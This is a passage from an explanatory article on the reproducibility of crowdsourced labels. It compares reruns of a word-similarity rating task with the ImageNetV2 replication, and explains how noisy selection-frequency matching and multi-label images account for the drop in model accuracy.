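The four programs had not changed, but their scores fell by roughly 0.15 to 0.18 between the original labels and the second rerun. The best program scored lower on the new labels than the worst had on the old ones, so someone who tested one program on the old labels and another on the new ones could easily draw the wrong conclusion. The order of the programs stayed the same, so comparisons are safer when every program is scored on the same round of labels.

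#### Four suspects and no verdict

The third step is to list the recorded differences, and at this point the case stalls, because four conditions changed together:

| Condition | Original round | Reruns | Possible test today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Published in 2001 | About 2019 | Compare raters old enough to remember the news of the 1990s with younger ones |
| Platform | Before Mechanical Turk existed | Mechanical Turk, now closed | Compare two platforms that are still open |
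| Raters | 13 or 16 people per pair | 13 people per pair, 50 in total in the first rerun | Recruit groups that differ in country or education |
| Workload | Every rater scored every pair | Raters scored as many or as few pairs as they liked | Assign new raters at random to all 353 pairs or to 25 |

Inel and colleagues take the changed pairs as evidence that time and familiarity affect labels. The names in those pairs support this, since a heavier workload is unlikely to have affected Arafat in particular. But familiarity depends on the raters as well as the year. Inel and colleagues cite a paper by Sen and others (2015), whose title mentions "Arafat" and "peace". It found that labels from Mechanical Turk workers do not carry over to other communities when a task depends on knowledge. If Mechanical Turk had existed in 2001, its workers might also have given that pair a low score.

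The wider spread in the ordinary pairs could come from less careful work or from how many pairs each rater scored. A rater who scores all 353 pairs can settle into a steady use of the scale, while someone who scores a handful has little to compare them with.

The normalised values don't show which of these explanations is right, because all four conditions would produce a gap between the original round and the reruns. They do rule out the task being too unstable to repeat, because the two reruns matched well.

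The workload test would isolate its cause best, because both groups would work at the same time on the same platform and each rater would be randomly assigned a number of pairs to score. The effect of the date can't be tested directly, because nobody can recruit the raters of 2001 again. Older raters are an imperfect substitute, since they have also lived through the years since then.

### ImageNet: a cause that somebody tested

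ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers have long used to train and test image-recognition models. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set of 10,000 photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. They took images from the same website, Flickr, and from a similar period. Workers on Mechanical Turk again saw grids of 48 images and selected those that belonged to a given category.

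Models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new images, and one of the best models went from 82.9% to 72.2%. The fall was far too large to be chance, since a test set of this size has a margin of error of about one point.

Researchers had tuned their models to the old test set for years, but the results did not look like overfitting. Each extra point on the old test came with about 1.1 points on the new one, and the models' ranking hardly changed. With overfitting, the newest models should have gained little on the new images. Recht and colleagues suspected small differences in the labelling instead, and listed the workers, their location, the date, the task format and the pay as possible sources.

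They could not separate these, but they did vary one other condition, the rule for choosing images. It depends on an image's *selection frequency*, the share of workers who select it for its category. They made three test sets from the same Flickr images and the same workers' answers:

| Rule for choosing ten images per category | Average selection frequency | Change in accuracy from the original test set |
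|---|---|---|
| Match the selection frequencies of the original images | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Take images that at least 70% of workers selected | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Take the images that workers selected most often | 93% | +2.1 points |

The choice of rule alone changed accuracy by about 14 points, but it did not seem to explain the main result. That result came from the first set, whose images had a slightly higher average selection frequency than the 71% for the original images, so they should have been no harder.

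#### Noise in the matching

In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found a flaw in the matching. Only about ten workers had judged each image, so its measured selection frequency depended partly on chance. Engstrom and colleagues compare the problem to matching fair coins with double-headed ones. If someone flips a thousand fair coins ten times each, about one will come up heads every time. Only more flips would distinguish that coin from a double-headed one.

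The same thing happens with photographs. ImageNet's images had already passed a selection, while the new candidates were raw search results, many of them poor examples of their category. If eight of ten workers select a raw search result, it is more likely to have reached that count by chance than an ImageNet image with the same count. Matching the counts therefore lets in images that are harder than the ImageNet images they are matched with.

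Engstrom and colleagues show the size of the effect in a simplified model. If *n* workers judge each image, the matched set behaves like a mixture of the intended images and unfiltered search results, in which the intended share is:

*n* ÷ (*n* + *c*)

The constant *c* depends on how the true selection frequencies of the search results are distributed. In their illustration, *c* is 4, so ten workers give an intended share of 71% and 40 workers give 91%. No finite number of workers removes the bias completely.

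They then tested the explanation by collecting new judgments from 40 workers per image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, whereas the new images had previously scored two points higher than the originals.

In this second round, Engstrom and colleagues also paid more and admitted only workers with an approval rate of at least 95%, which probably explains why both averages rose. (The paper's appendix gives the pay as 23 cents per grid in one place and 20 cents in another.) But the workers saw old and new images mixed in the same grid and didn't know which was which, so these changes are unlikely to have affected one set more than the other.

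Engstrom and colleagues also repeated the matching on Recht and colleagues' raw data, where pay and entry conditions were fixed. They used five workers per image instead of ten and changed nothing else. The accuracy gap grew from 12 to 14 points, as expected if the explanation is right. Nobody has run an equivalent test for word similarity.

Finally, they estimated how large the gap would have been if the two sets had truly matched:

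| Estimate | Gap in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original comparison | 11.7 points (± 1.0) |
| Matched again with the 40 new judgments per image | 5.7 points |
| The same, with a standard correction for the remaining noise | 4.6 points |
| Statistical model of the true selection frequencies | 3.6 points (± 1.5) |

Noise in the matching accounts for about 8 of the 11.7 points, according to the last estimate. That estimate depends on the form of the model, but the simpler methods also remove at least half the gap.

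#### What remains, and a later challenge

Engstrom and colleagues suggest several sources for the remaining 3.6 points. Some workers select more images than others regardless of what the images show, which adds noise that the model does not account for. Workers' standards may also have changed over the years. If so, the original images have passed both the old and new standards, while the new images have passed only the new ones. Engstrom and colleagues write that this is hard to study without knowing more about both experiments, so a fuller provenance record from the original project might have helped.

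Wong and colleagues recommend that anyone extending a dataset have the new raters also label some of the old items, then calculate normalised cross-replication reliability (xRR) between the old and new labels. A value near 1, with similar agreement among raters in each set, is good evidence that the new labels are consistent with the old ones. The check requires several raw labels per item from the original project. Some dataset creators, including ImageNet's, never reported an agreement score.

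A later explanation concerns the labels. Each ImageNet photograph has one official label, even if it shows several objects. If a photograph labelled "desk" also shows a keyboard, a model that answers "keyboard" is marked wrong. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) describes relabelling the new test set to allow several labels per image. About 24% of the images received two labels and another 24% received more than two. Models were consistently more accurate on images with a single label.

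*The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) reports that images with several valid labels are more common in the new test set than in the old one, and attributes a substantial part of the fall in accuracy to these images rather than to real failures by the models.

The two explanations may overlap. A worker looking for desks may skip a photograph dominated by a keyboard, so an image with several valid labels could also have a low selection frequency. Some of the 8 points that Engstrom and colleagues attribute to noisy matching would then be the same points that the later work attributes to multiple labels, and adding the two shares would count them twice. To separate the two effects, someone could compare old and new images that have the same number of valid labels and the same selection frequency, using enough workers per image to avoid noisy matching.
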